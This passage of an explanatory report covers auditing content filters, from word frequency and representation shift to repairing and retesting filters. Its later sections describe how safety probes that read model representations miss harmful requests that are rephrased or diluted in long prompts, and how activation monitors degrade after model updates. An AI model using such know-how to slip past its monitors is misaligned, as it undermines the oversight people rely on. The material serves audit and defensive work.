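In another test, a randomly chosen name scored higher than a randomly chosen verb 83% of the time after the correction, up from 65%. That counts as a success because names occur in more limited contexts than verbs. For an auditor it can be a drawback, since "Marjorie" would probably score well above "not" but contributes nothing to the warning. The score describes how a word is used across a whole collection, so it is the same in every sentence.

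### Importance that depends on the sentence

A measure of semantic weight has to take the sentence into account, because the same word can matter more in one sentence than in another. Removing "today" from "The shop is closed today" might make a reader think the shop has closed for good, but removing it from "Today I want to thank you all" changes almost nothing.

Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023), in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, trained one model to classify whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a second to classify whether two sentences mean the same thing. For each model, they trained another network to hide as many words as possible without changing the model's output. A word scores high if the network tends to leave it visible.

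To check the scores, they removed the words that the first model's network rated lowest and tested the second model on the rest. With all the words present, the second model was right 85.1% of the time.

| Share of words removed from both sentences | Lowest-scoring words removed | Random words removed |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 82.6% | 70.0% |
| **50%** | 78.0% | 59.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the scores clearly identify many words the second model does not need. But random deletion is an easy method to beat. Articles, prepositions and conjunctions had low scores on average, so deleting the most common words might have done nearly as well. Javorský and colleagues did not compare their scores with frequency or any other measure.

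They also found that most words' scores varied strongly with context. The gap between a word's lowest and highest score was often large, particularly in the model used to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The typical variation is probably smaller than these gaps, because each gap comes from the two most extreme of at least ten uses. They had also rescaled the scores in each sentence to run from 0 to 1, so a word's score can change just because its neighbours are different.

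Averages for types of word can hide the cases that matter most to an auditor. Particles scored low on average, but the grammatical scheme that Javorský and colleagues used counts both "not" and the "to" in "to eat" as particles. "Not" could still score high in the warning about the medicine. An auditor should therefore look at the scores for individual sentences. A word that is unimportant for judging paraphrases can also be decisive under a particular policy.

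### Why a correlation doesn't settle one case

Frequency has advantages over these alternatives. Counting words takes little computation and no trained model, and anyone can check the result. It also works on average. Church and Gale found that rare words tend to be richer in content, and Xing and colleagues' token-compression experiments suggest the same. This tendency may be good enough for choosing which groups of words to test first.

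Word frequency is much less useful for judging one word in one sentence. Suppose rarity and average semantic weight had a strong correlation of 0.7 across the vocabulary. If both followed a normal distribution, the rarer of two randomly chosen words would have more semantic weight about 75% of the time. An eight-word sentence contains 28 pairs, so frequency would put about seven in the wrong order. This estimate assumes each word always has its average weight, but the two sentences with "today" show how far a word's weight can differ from that average.

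A correlation can also be high mainly because the words cover a very wide range of frequencies. Across 193 words, Church and Gale found a correlation of −0.994 between log frequency and inverse document frequency, but frequency could not distinguish "boycott" from "somewhat" because the two were equally common. An auditor faces the same problem whenever choosing between words of similar frequency.

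An auditor can still use frequency to find unfamiliar vocabulary, then add tests for common words that reverse or limit a statement, such as "not", "never", "only", "unless" and "without". These words are few enough to test individually, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the word being tested. The auditor also needs random samples of unflagged text to find remarks like "Everyone was happier before you came", which contain no single word worth listing.

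## Using representation shift to see which words matter

To measure representation shift, an auditor encodes a text with a language model, removes or replaces one word, encodes the new version, and calculates the distance between the two representations. A large shift suggests that the word matters to the text, at least as that model encodes it. Because the model encodes each sentence as a whole, removing the same word can cause a large shift in one sentence and a very small one in another. Word frequency can't show that "not" reverses the warning about the medicine, because a word's count is the same in every sentence.

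Testing a word by removing it is an old idea. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed erasing words, phrases or parts of a model's internal representation and measuring the effect on the model's decision. When the model is a filter, that effect is the change in its score. Representation shift instead measures the change in the encoding, so it doesn't depend on a policy or a threshold.

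### Two ways to measure distance

If a and b are the representations of the two versions, the usual distances are:

Euclidean distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …]

Cosine distance = 1 − (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a is √(a₁² + a₂² + …). Euclidean distance measures how far apart the two points are. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them, so doubling every number in a representation doesn't change it.

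Real encoders use hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the difference. Suppose an encoder represents "Honestly, you numpty" as (3, 4):

| Version | Representation | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without "numpty"** | (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.04 |
| **Without "honestly"** | (6, 8) | 5 | 0 |

The cosine distance for the version without "numpty" is 1 − (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.04. The two measures rank the words differently, so an auditor should choose one before looking at the results, or report both.

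### Choosing the edit, the layer and the encoder

Removing a word can break the grammar, and some of the shift may come from that damage. A placeholder keeps the text the same length but is itself unusual in a sentence. Replacing the word with a similar one keeps the text natural, but the result depends heavily on the substitute.

*MDERank* (2021) finds a document's key phrases by replacing every occurrence of a phrase with placeholders, encoding the document again with BERT, and ranking phrases by how much the representation changes. On six collections of scientific papers and news articles, its average F1 for the top 15 phrases was 23.9, compared with 20.9 for a method that used BERT to compare each phrase directly with the document. This is good evidence that shift can find phrases that carry a text's topic. But the method considered only phrases built from nouns and adjectives, so the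 result is not evidence that shift would find "not".

The choice of layer also matters because each layer mixes more of the surrounding text into a word's representation. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) followed the word "ashamed" through the 12 layers of a BERT model. Up to the ninth layer, the vocabulary item closest to the word's representation was still "ashamed", but by the eleventh it was no longer among the five closest. The paper concludes that early layers are the better guide to what the model does with each word. In the key-phrase experiments, however, the last layer worked best by a small margin. Early layers are probably better for questions about individual words, and late layers for questions about the whole text. An auditor can try a few layers on a small set of texts, then choose one to use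 throughout.

The encoder should be a different model from the filter. If the filter never learned what "numpty" means, removing the word may hardly change the filter's own representation, which would make the word look unimportant. A separate encoder that has learned the word can show that it matters, but an encoder trained on text similar to the filter's may have the same gaps.

The encoder also has to register small words that change a sentence's meaning. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the negation nearer than the paraphrase to the original, and the ninth placed them equally near. In a larger set of sentences, the paraphrase was nearer 77% of the time when people had rated it very similar to the original,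 but the negation was nearer about half the time when they had rated it only roughly similar.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the encoders, because negating a sentence usually adds a word while paraphrasing it replaces several. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) reports that, without controlling for edit size, reversing a statement moved its representation less than restating it did in all 180 cases. When the edits were matched for size, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. An auditor should therefore compare the shift for "not" only with the shift for other one-word edits.

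*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) tests encoders by comparing the effect of inserting a negation with the effect of inserting words that don't change the meaning. Some encoders did not distinguish the two, and some were strongly affected by the inserted word's position. An auditor could run the same test with pairs such as "The medicine is not safe" and "The medicine is indeed safe", and reject any encoder that treats the two insertions alike.

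### Rarer tokens cause larger shifts

In their main experiments, Conti and colleagues connect representation shift with frequency, using a BERT model tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced a token with its nearest neighbour, the other token in the vocabulary with the most similar representation, and measured how far the text's representation moved.

They first looked for the tokens that mattered least. In each of 500 texts, they found the five tokens whose replacement caused the smallest shift. Most of these tokens were punctuation marks or numbers. Euclidean distance and two alternatives gave almost the same results, with correlations of 0.99. They did not try cosine distance for this step.

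They then took the logarithm of each token's frequency, rescaled it from 0 to 1, and divided the scale into ten bins. They chose 50 sentences for each bin, or fewer in the highest bins, which contain few different tokens. Across the whole scale, there was a clear trend for rarer tokens to have larger shifts, but this doesn't show how well frequency predicts the shift for a single word.

Conti and colleagues measured these shifts in the embedding layer, where BERT looks up a starting representation for each token before taking the other words into account. At that stage, replacing "not" has almost the same effect in every sentence. The shifts therefore mostly measure how far a token is from its nearest neighbour. That distance is a fixed property of the token, like its frequency, so the experiment is less informative about sentences than it might seem.

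### Why frequency and shift are not independent evidence

Conti and colleagues suggest two reasons for the larger shifts. Rare words often play a more central role in a sentence. Rare tokens also tend to have worse neighbours, because the model has learned less about them and has fewer similar tokens. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only the first concerns meaning.

Suppose the nearest neighbour of "idiot" is "fool", at a distance of 0.3, and the nearest neighbour of "numpty" is "grumpy", at 0.9. "Idiot" and "numpty" mean much the same and carry about the same weight in "you idiot" and "you numpty". But the shift for "numpty" is three times as large, because "grumpy" is a poor substitute for it. An auditor who finds that "numpty" is rare and also causes a large shift has partly measured the same thing twice.

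Common words can also have misleading neighbours. In the film-review model, "proud" was among the closest tokens to "ashamed", and swapping one for the other would reverse a sentence's meaning while moving its representation relatively little. Numbers are usually close to each other in the representation too, but "Take 10 tablets" and "Take 20 tablets" are very different instructions.

One partial remedy is to compare each word with others of similar frequency. Suppose words about as rare as "numpty" have an average shift of 0.45, and words about as common as "never" have an average of 0.10:

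| Word | Shift | Average for similar frequency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"numpty"** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **"never"** | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

"Numpty" has the larger raw shift, but "never" stands out more among words of similar frequency. Adjusting for frequency removes only its average effect. A word can still have unusually poor neighbours for its frequency, so an auditor should try removing the word as well as replacing it.

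### Ranking tokens by shift

Developers have also used shift to decide which tokens a model can discard to save computation. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shift*, did this for images and videos, where each token stands for a small patch of the picture. They define shift slightly differently, as the distance a token's representation moves when it passes through one layer, and they discarded the tokens that moved least.

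They tested the method on matching videos with written descriptions. On one dataset, the larger of two models ranked the right match first 58.7% of the time with all its tokens. Discarding tokens by shift lowered this to 56.5%, and discarding them by attention, a more common measure of how much a model uses each token, lowered it to 50.2%. With the smaller model, attention did better than shift on some datasets.

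They also found that Euclidean distance identified the important tokens more reliably than cosine distance, which did poorly in the deeper layers. This is only a weak reason to try Euclidean distance first in an audit, because the tokens were not words and nobody removed one to see how the rest of the representation changed.

### Comparing shift with the filter's score

Representation shift is most useful on a test set that people have already labelled. For each class of words, the auditor takes texts that contain one, removes it, and records both the shift in a separate encoder and the fall in the filter's score. Suppose the averages over 100 texts per class, with the shifts measured by removing words and compared within similar frequencies, fall into this pattern:

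| | Filter's score falls a lot | Filter's score barely falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Large shift** | Plain insults ("idiot", "nitwit"): shift 0.30, fall 0.55 | Regional insults ("numpty", "wazzock"): shift 0.28, fall 0.04 |
| **Small shift** | Mild swearing for emphasis ("bloody", "damn"): shift 0.06, fall 0.40 | Fillers ("anyway", "well"): shift 0.05, fall 0.01 |

The filter handles plain insults and fillers as expected. Regional insults shift the encoder's representation about as much as plain ones but hardly affect the filter, so they are a possible blind spot. Mild swearing hardly shifts the representation but does affect the filter. This suggests that the filter reacts to words that add little to the meaning, which may cause false alarms.

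The small fall for regional insults is hard to interpret because their scores are already low. If the filter gives a text 0.05, removing a word can't lower the score by more than 0.05. Measuring the fall in log-odds, which Pinneri and Louizos used to combine the scores of paraphrases, reduces this problem. A fall from 0.05 to 0.01 is a change of 1.65 in log-odds, slightly more than the 1.56 for a fall from 0.95 to 0.80. If removing a regional insult lowers the log-odds, the filter has learned something about these insults, and the low scores may have another cause.

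A large shift also doesn't mean that a word matters under the policy. In "You painted that fence like a nitwit", removing "fence" may change the representation more than removing "nitwit", but the sentence is still an insult. People should therefore check a sample of the edited texts. If removing the regional insult makes 80 of 100 texts acceptable under the policy but hardly changes the filter's scores, there is a much stronger case for a blind spot. The shift is a quick way to choose which classes people should check, but their verdicts are the evidence about meaning.

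The averages should cover several different words and texts of similar length. The shift for one word can vary with the sentence, the encoder and how the encoder splits the word into tokens. An average over 100 texts is steadier. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% margin of error is about 0.03. That calculation assumes the shifts are independent, so 100 sentences containing "numpty" would support a conclusion about "numpty" but not about regional insults in general. Class averages are enough to show developers what to investigate, so the auditor need not publish a list of words that the filter overlooks.

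### What distorts the measure

#### Common words in text representations

General-purpose language models can give too much weight to common words when used as encoders. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, took the representation of a whole passage and calculated which vocabulary items it most resembled. For a passage about interpreting language models, the top items from a Llama model included "the", "a" and "in". After they removed the part of the representation that mostly encodes frequent tokens, the top items included "activations" and "representations".

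When a model's representations of all texts share a large component, cosine distance can make real differences between them look small. The representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding 10 to every number gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine distance of only 0.005. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases. An auditor who uses cosine distance with such a model may see tiny shifts for every word and wrongly conclude that no word matters.

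The correction by Wu and colleagues needs no further training. It raised average scores on 49 standard datasets by 3–14% with half of the numbers in each representation kept, depending on the model and the prompt. They did not test it on shifts caused by removing single words, so the auditor would still have to check whether it makes those shifts agree better with human judgements.

#### Tokens with unusual effects

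Some tokens change a representation for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, found 868 "sticky" tokens across 40 encoders. These tokens pull the similarity between any two texts towards a typical value for that encoder. Many were symbols that encoders use internally or fragments of words in other languages, but some were ordinary words, such as "carpet" in one model.

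Inserting sticky tokens into the texts of a medical search task cut one encoder's score from 28.6 to 13.7, while ordinary tokens left it at 28.5. The larger encoders in the comparison lost much less. Chen and colleagues inserted each token repeatedly, eight times in their search for sticky tokens, so a single occurrence may have little effect. Still, a surprisingly large or small shift for one word is worth checking with a second encoder, since different families of encoders often have different sticky tokens.

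#### Cosine distance and frequent words

Frequency can also distort comparisons of a word's representations in two sentences. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) took pairs of sentences that share a word and compared BERT's representations of that word with human judgements of whether it had the same meaning in both. Among the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54%. Cosine similarity, with a cut-off tuned on the same collection, classified only 25% as having the same meaning.

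This is probably because BERT's representations of a frequent word are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues found the smallest sphere that enclosed BERT's representations of ten uses of the word. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Frequent words also tend to have more senses, but frequency still helped to predict the radius after accounting for the number of senses.

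They explain the effect with a two-dimensional example. Draw a circle around all the representations of a word, and a line from the origin that just touches the circle. If the circle has radius r and its centre is at distance c from the origin, the angle across it is 2 × arcsin(r / c). Suppose people would accept as similar anything within 20 degrees of the line:

| | Radius | Distance to centre | Angle across the circle | Share within 20 degrees |
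|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare word** | 2 | 10 | 23° | 87% |
| **Frequent word** | 5 | 10 | 60° | 33% |

The shares are calculated assuming that the representations are spread evenly over the angle. With the same 20-degree limit, cosine similarity would reject far more uses of the frequent word.

This bias is the opposite of the one in the film-review experiment. Replacing a token with its neighbour makes rare words look more important, while comparing a word's own representations by cosine makes frequent words look more changeable. An auditor therefore can't apply the same frequency correction to every version of the measure. Zhou and colleagues found that a simple correction hardly helped, since adding frequency to a model that predicted human ratings raised the share of variation explained from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later method that its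 developers found effective, which discounts the length of a word's representation according to the word's frequency.

### Filters that read representations have blind spots too

Probes, such as the one Anthropic uses to screen Claude's exchanges, are filters that read a model's representations directly. If those representations contain so much about meaning, probes might avoid the problems of unfamiliar words and misleading vocabulary. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes recognise harmful requests or only the wording that usually comes with them.

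Each probe was trained on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones, across seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. On new examples from the same sets, the probes were right at least 98% of the time. On two other sets of harmful requests, they missed between 57% and 100%. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original sets, so those sets were a poor test of whether a probe had learned about harm.

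In another experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request with harmless content but kept the structure, as in "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased them in a different instruction style, the probes passed 83–100% of them. The probes had evidently learned to react to the form of the request. They also reacted to alarming words, wrongly flagging 40–80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

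Using another layer didn't solve the problem. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all missed more than half of one unfamiliar set of harmful requests. But three of the models classified at least 96% of the requests correctly when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether the requests were harmful. This suggests that the models could recognise the harm but the probes had learned to detect something else. The narrow training data is probably part of the reason, because a probe could do well on it by recognising a request's style.

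Filters can also miss harmful requests in long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or among large amounts of code.

| How the probe combines its scores for individual tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
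|---|---|---|---|
| **Average over the whole text** | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| **Weighted average, with learned weights** | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| **Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens** | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| **Highest-scoring single tokens** | 8% | 0% | 44% |

Averaging token scores fails on long texts because the harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. Suppose a request has 100 harmful tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. With 50 other tokens, the average is 3. With 899,900 others, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 that a harmless text would score. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the filter would then flag harmless texts too. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution, but in a long text a few harmless tokens are likely to score high by chance.

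The probe with 10-token windows was the best compromise among these four, and the work led to the use of probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe on long prompts, which missed only 1.3% of the long attacks but cost 22 times as much to train. The windowed probe fixed the problem with length but still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation.

Dilution also affects representation shift. If an encoder represents a text by the average of its tokens, removing one word usually causes a much smaller shift in a 1,000-word text than in a 10-word text. An auditor can avoid much of this effect by measuring the shift in the sentence that contains the word, or in a passage of fixed length, as long as the passage includes enough context to show what the word means.

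### Does shift help to find misses?

None of these studies tested whether choosing texts by representation shift finds more of a filter's misses than random sampling does. The key-phrase results show only that representation shift can find words that matter to a topic, and the film-review results show only that it is related to frequency.

A fair test would check whether shift helps find misses better than word frequency alone. The auditor could draw 2,000 unflagged texts containing a word with an unusually large shift, then 2,000 texts of similar length containing an equally rare word with a small shift. Suppose labellers find 12 misses in the high-shift sample, 10 in the matched sample and 4 in a random sample of the same size. The yield would be 3 for the high-shift sample and 2.5 for the matched sample. Most of the improvement over random sampling would then come from choosing rare words,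 and the remaining difference of two misses could easily be chance.

Calculating shift also takes far more computation than counting words. To test every word in 992,000 unflagged texts of 20 words each, the encoder would have to process about 21 million texts, including the originals. An auditor could reduce the computation by counting words first and calculating shifts only for texts that contain an unfamiliar word, but that would leave out insults and threats made entirely of common words, where word frequency is least useful.

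## Tracing the cause, repairing the filter and testing again

An auditor may have good evidence that a filter misses regional insults such as "numpty" without knowing why. The developers may have trained it on too few examples, or on mislabelled ones. The filter may rely on a few familiar insults, its threshold may be too high, or its policy may not clearly cover teasing. Each cause needs a different repair, and the wrong repair can add false alarms without catching the missed texts.

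### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Observation that points to it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing training examples** | The training data rarely contains the wording, and the filter flags the same texts once a familiar synonym replaces it | Add labelled examples |
| **Wrong training labels** | The training data contains plenty of similar texts, but people who relabel them often disagree with the original labels | Correct the labels and retrain |
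| **Over-reliance on a few words** | Adding or removing one word changes the verdict even when the text's status under the policy stays the same | Add contrasting examples |
| **Threshold** | The misses score just below the threshold and above nearly all harmless texts | Lower the threshold |
| **Policy** | Careful labellers disagree about the texts, or a guard model changes its verdict when someone clarifies the policy | Rewrite the policy |

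Apparent misses may also be labelling errors. Zaratiana and colleagues read a selection of GLiGuard's errors and traced a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels in the test sets. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that one public dataset labels some harmless requests unsafe because they touch on a sensitive topic. In both cases, developers reviewed disagreements with their own system. This favours the system, because a wrong label that it matches still counts as a correct verdict. An auditor should also recheck a random sample of texts on which the filter and the label agree.

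Labellers can disagree for different reasons, which need different fixes. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model for each labeller that predicts the person's labels from the concepts a text mentions, such as ammunition. Comparing these models can reveal that one labeller judged the user's question when the instructions asked only about the reply. That labeller needs better training. If people read "offensive language" differently, the policy needs clearer wording. If they understand the policy but disagree about what is harmful, rewording won't settle the disagreement, and someone has to decide whose view the policy should follow.

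A filter may miss "numpty" because its training data lacked examples of the word, or because it relies too heavily on a few words such as "idiot". To tell these causes apart, the auditor can test hostile sentences made of ordinary words, such as "Everyone was happier before you came". If the filter catches most of these, it probably just hasn't learned "numpty". If it misses them too, training it on more examples of "numpty" will fix little beyond that word.

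### How OpenAI repaired its moderation filter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation service. The main difficulty was that some violations were very rare. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

The researchers used active learning to choose which texts people should label. They picked some at random, some that the filter scored above a threshold, and some with scores close to 0.5, where its classification was least certain. In an experiment with three rounds of about 2,000 texts, violations were 10 to 22 times as common in texts selected this way as in a random sample, depending on the category. Self-harm violations made up 1.85% of the selected texts and 0.09% of the random sample.

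These multiples include violations that the filter already caught, so they do not measure how many misses were found. The highest multiple, for hateful threats, is also imprecise. If the figures cover all three rounds, it comes from about 40 violations in one sample and 2 in the other, so the true multiple could be as low as 5.

To find wrong labels, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They flagged every text whose label contradicted the score, and people checked a random portion. If more than 30% of those labels were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged texts. This method catches scattered mistakes better than consistent ones. If labellers marked nearly every "numpty" as harmless, both models would learn the same error and their scores would match the wrong labels.

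Markov and colleagues used input reduction to find which words caused a flag. A program removes tokens from a flagged text while the score stays at or above 0.8. "After that meeting, I honestly think you are a nitwit" might shrink to "nitwit". On average, texts shrank from 722.3 characters to 15.9. The team estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, and concluded that the filter usually relied on the right features. But a plain list of abusive words would also do well on this test, so the 97% doesn't show that the filter responds to the meaning of the sentences.

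The other 3% exposed some real faults, such as full stops raising the score. The team also found that the filter could flag the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful on its own. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, all from HateCheck, and 17 of them were hateful, so a filter that reacted only to the phrase would have been right on 81% of them.

Input reduction starts from flagged texts, so it can't directly explain a miss, but it can suggest what to test. If most flagged insults shrink to the same dozen words, the auditor should try insults that contain none of them.

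To break such associations, the team added 69,000 synthetic examples. Some came from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", with either a group of people or an object such as a "black blanket" as the subject. Neither a group's name nor a negative adjective was then enough to make a sentence hateful. Later they added 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's own traffic. The scores below are average precision across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect:

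| Category | Public data only | With synthetic examples | With labelled traffic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate** | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| **Harassment** | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| **Self-harm** | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| **Graphic violence** | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped with hate, but the score for graphic violence fell by almost half. Anyone who retested only the hate category would have missed this. Labelled traffic helped more in all four of these categories, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the team added it last and the test texts also came from OpenAI's traffic. Performance fell when the team added a synthetic set twice the size of the existing training data, with automatic labels that nobody had checked.

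### What developers do differently now

OpenAI's team had to retrain its filter to change what it caught. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that filters with fixed categories, such as WildGuard and OpenAI's current moderation service, still have to be retrained, while a guard model that accepts a written policy may only need a sentence of that policy edited.

Other systems look up labelled examples when they judge a text. *Case as Judge* (2026) classifies each new text by a vote among the labels of similar past cases, and moderators relabel the affected cases when the policy changes. Li, Xiao and colleagues report in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (2025) that such a system can start enforcing rules against new kinds of violation within days. But looking up examples may not help with unfamiliar words, because a system whose encoder has not learned what "numpty" means may retrieve the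 wrong cases.

Language models now do much of the labelling, which makes it cheaper to add examples but can introduce errors on a large scale. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model labelled 1.25 million news comments and flagged 22.3% of them. It caught 65% of the comments that people had labelled toxic and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the rest. These rates imply that only about 22% of its flags matched the human labels. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of toxicity, but a filter trained on Haiku's labels would flag far too many comments.

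*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) states that the error rate in labels for harmless text must be lower than the filter's target false-alarm rate. Its developers combine labels from several language models with human review, starting with examples that have borderline scores. Developers can also search for training examples that make a filter worse. *SafeLens* (2026) does this for a video filter, but warns that the method may discard some correctly labelled examples.

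### What each repair costs in false alarms

Suppose the filter from the earlier examples screens 1 million messages in a month and raises 2,000 false alarms. It also passes 1,600 messages that contain "numpty". Of these, 300 insult someone and 1,300 are harmless, such as "I felt like a numpty". All 1,600 score near zero. The table compares five repairs, with invented but plausible error rates:

| Repair | Assumption | Insults caught, out of 300 | New false alarms |
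|---|---|---|---|
| **Add "numpty" to a word list** | The list flags every use | 300 | 1,300 |
| **Retrain on contrasting pairs** | Catches 80% of the insults, flags 5% of the harmless uses | 240 | 65 |
| **Lower the threshold** | Flags the highest-scoring 1% of passed messages | 0 | about 8,900 |
| **Add a second filter** | Catches 60% of the insults, flags 1% of all harmless messages | 180 | about 9,900 |
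| **Have people review every "numpty"** | They catch 95% of the insults, flag 2% of the harmless uses | 285 | 26 |

The word list is the quickest repair, but it increases false alarms by 65%. It suits words with almost no harmless uses. Training on contrasting pairs, such as "You numpty" and "I felt like a numpty", can help the filter learn more than the word itself. But retraining can change verdicts on any text, so the true number of new false alarms may be much higher than 65. Training for consistency across paraphrases needs no new labels, but it can't help when the filter passes every version of an insult.

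Lowering the threshold would catch about 990 other violations but none of these insults. The second filter would catch other misses as well as these insults, but with nearly a million harmless messages, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean nearly 10,000 false alarms. Running it only on messages that contain "numpty" would still catch 180 insults and add just 13 false alarms. This uses the word list to select messages for the second filter rather than to block them.

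Human review is the most accurate option here. One person reviewing 600 messages an hour would need less than three hours a month. But review delays messages and becomes impractical for common words.

### Training a filter on its own failures

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how much a filter improves when developers repeatedly find its failures and train it on them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter for a model that continues stories. The filter had to reject any continuation in which someone gets hurt, and about 2.4% of unfiltered continuations broke this rule.

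The first version of the filter was trained on about 166,000 labelled texts. For later versions, up to 19,000 of these were replaced with examples from attempts to fool the filter, some written by people and some paraphrased by a language model.

| | First filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Misses among 2,447 violations in random text** | 2 | 2 |
| **Estimated share of accepted continuations with an injury** | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
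| **False-alarm rate** | 25.5% | 24.5% |

People could still fool the final filter, but it took them about twice as long, and the filter caught more of the texts written to fool the other versions. The experiment found no measurable improvement on random text, but such an improvement would be hard to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.003% to 0.0015% would require separate random samples of about 1.6 million labelled texts each.

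The low miss rate also depended on a very strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. The story generator could replace a rejected continuation with a new one, and readers found the results almost as good as unfiltered ones. But a chat service would be unusable if it blocked a quarter of its users' harmless messages.

### Testing the repaired filter

An auditor can't tell whether a repair worked by retesting the filter on the texts that revealed the blind spot, especially if the developers trained on them. The auditor needs new insults, new harmless texts for contrast, and some words that the developers did not add in the repair. If the developers trained the filter on "numpty" and it still misses "wazzock", they have fixed the gap for that word but not for the class of insults it belongs to.

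The auditor should also look for damage elsewhere. An efficient way is to run the old and new filters on the same traffic and label only the texts whose verdict changed. Suppose the verdict changes for 900 of 1 million messages:

| Change | Break the policy | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Newly flagged** | 320 | 180 |
| **Newly passed** | 60 | 340 |

The new filter catches 260 more violations than the old one and raises 160 fewer false alarms. Measuring this requires labelling only the 900 texts on which the two filters disagree. Estimating how many violations both filters miss still requires a random sample. The 60 violations that the old filter caught and the new one passes are also worth reading closely, because if most of them are threats, the repair has probably created a new blind spot.

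### Why an audit expires

An audit covers one version of a filter and text from one period. New slang can make its results out of date even if nobody changes the filter. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) lists new threats and model updates among the reasons that performance is hard to track over time. Dobi and colleagues therefore retest Pinterest's automatic labeller at intervals on new sets of expert-labelled posts.

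Model updates are a particular risk for probes and other filters that read a language model's representations, because an update changes the numbers the filter reads even if the developers don't change the filter.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this by adding random noise to representations of Civil Comments texts. The AUC of their toxicity classifier fell from at least 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Most of the errors had high confidence scores, so an operator who watched only those scores could easily miss the failure.

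The noise that caused this collapse was enough to rotate a representation by about 31 degrees, not the roughly 1 degree given in the paper. Each representation had a length of 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 numbers, so the noise had a total length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6.

Real updates can move representations that far without the same effect. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four models and applied them to later models built from them. In the versions retrained on a stronger model's answers, the representations of individual prompts had rotated by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by no more than about 0.05 in any comparison and often rose.

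The likely reason is that an update moves similar texts in similar ways, which can leave their order almost unchanged, whereas random noise moves each text independently and scrambles the order. Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may behave differently from their simulation. They also report a collapse when they moved every text in the same direction, which is surprising because such a shift should hardly affect the order.

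Some real updates do harm probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), but in only 1–3% after quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely). Probes for private information degraded most. Probes trained on the prompts Tsatsos used were the most stable, which may partly explain why the results differ. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found drops of 8–10 points on those prompts after small safety updates to one model. An operator therefore can't assume that a probe will still work after an update just because it worked after the last one.

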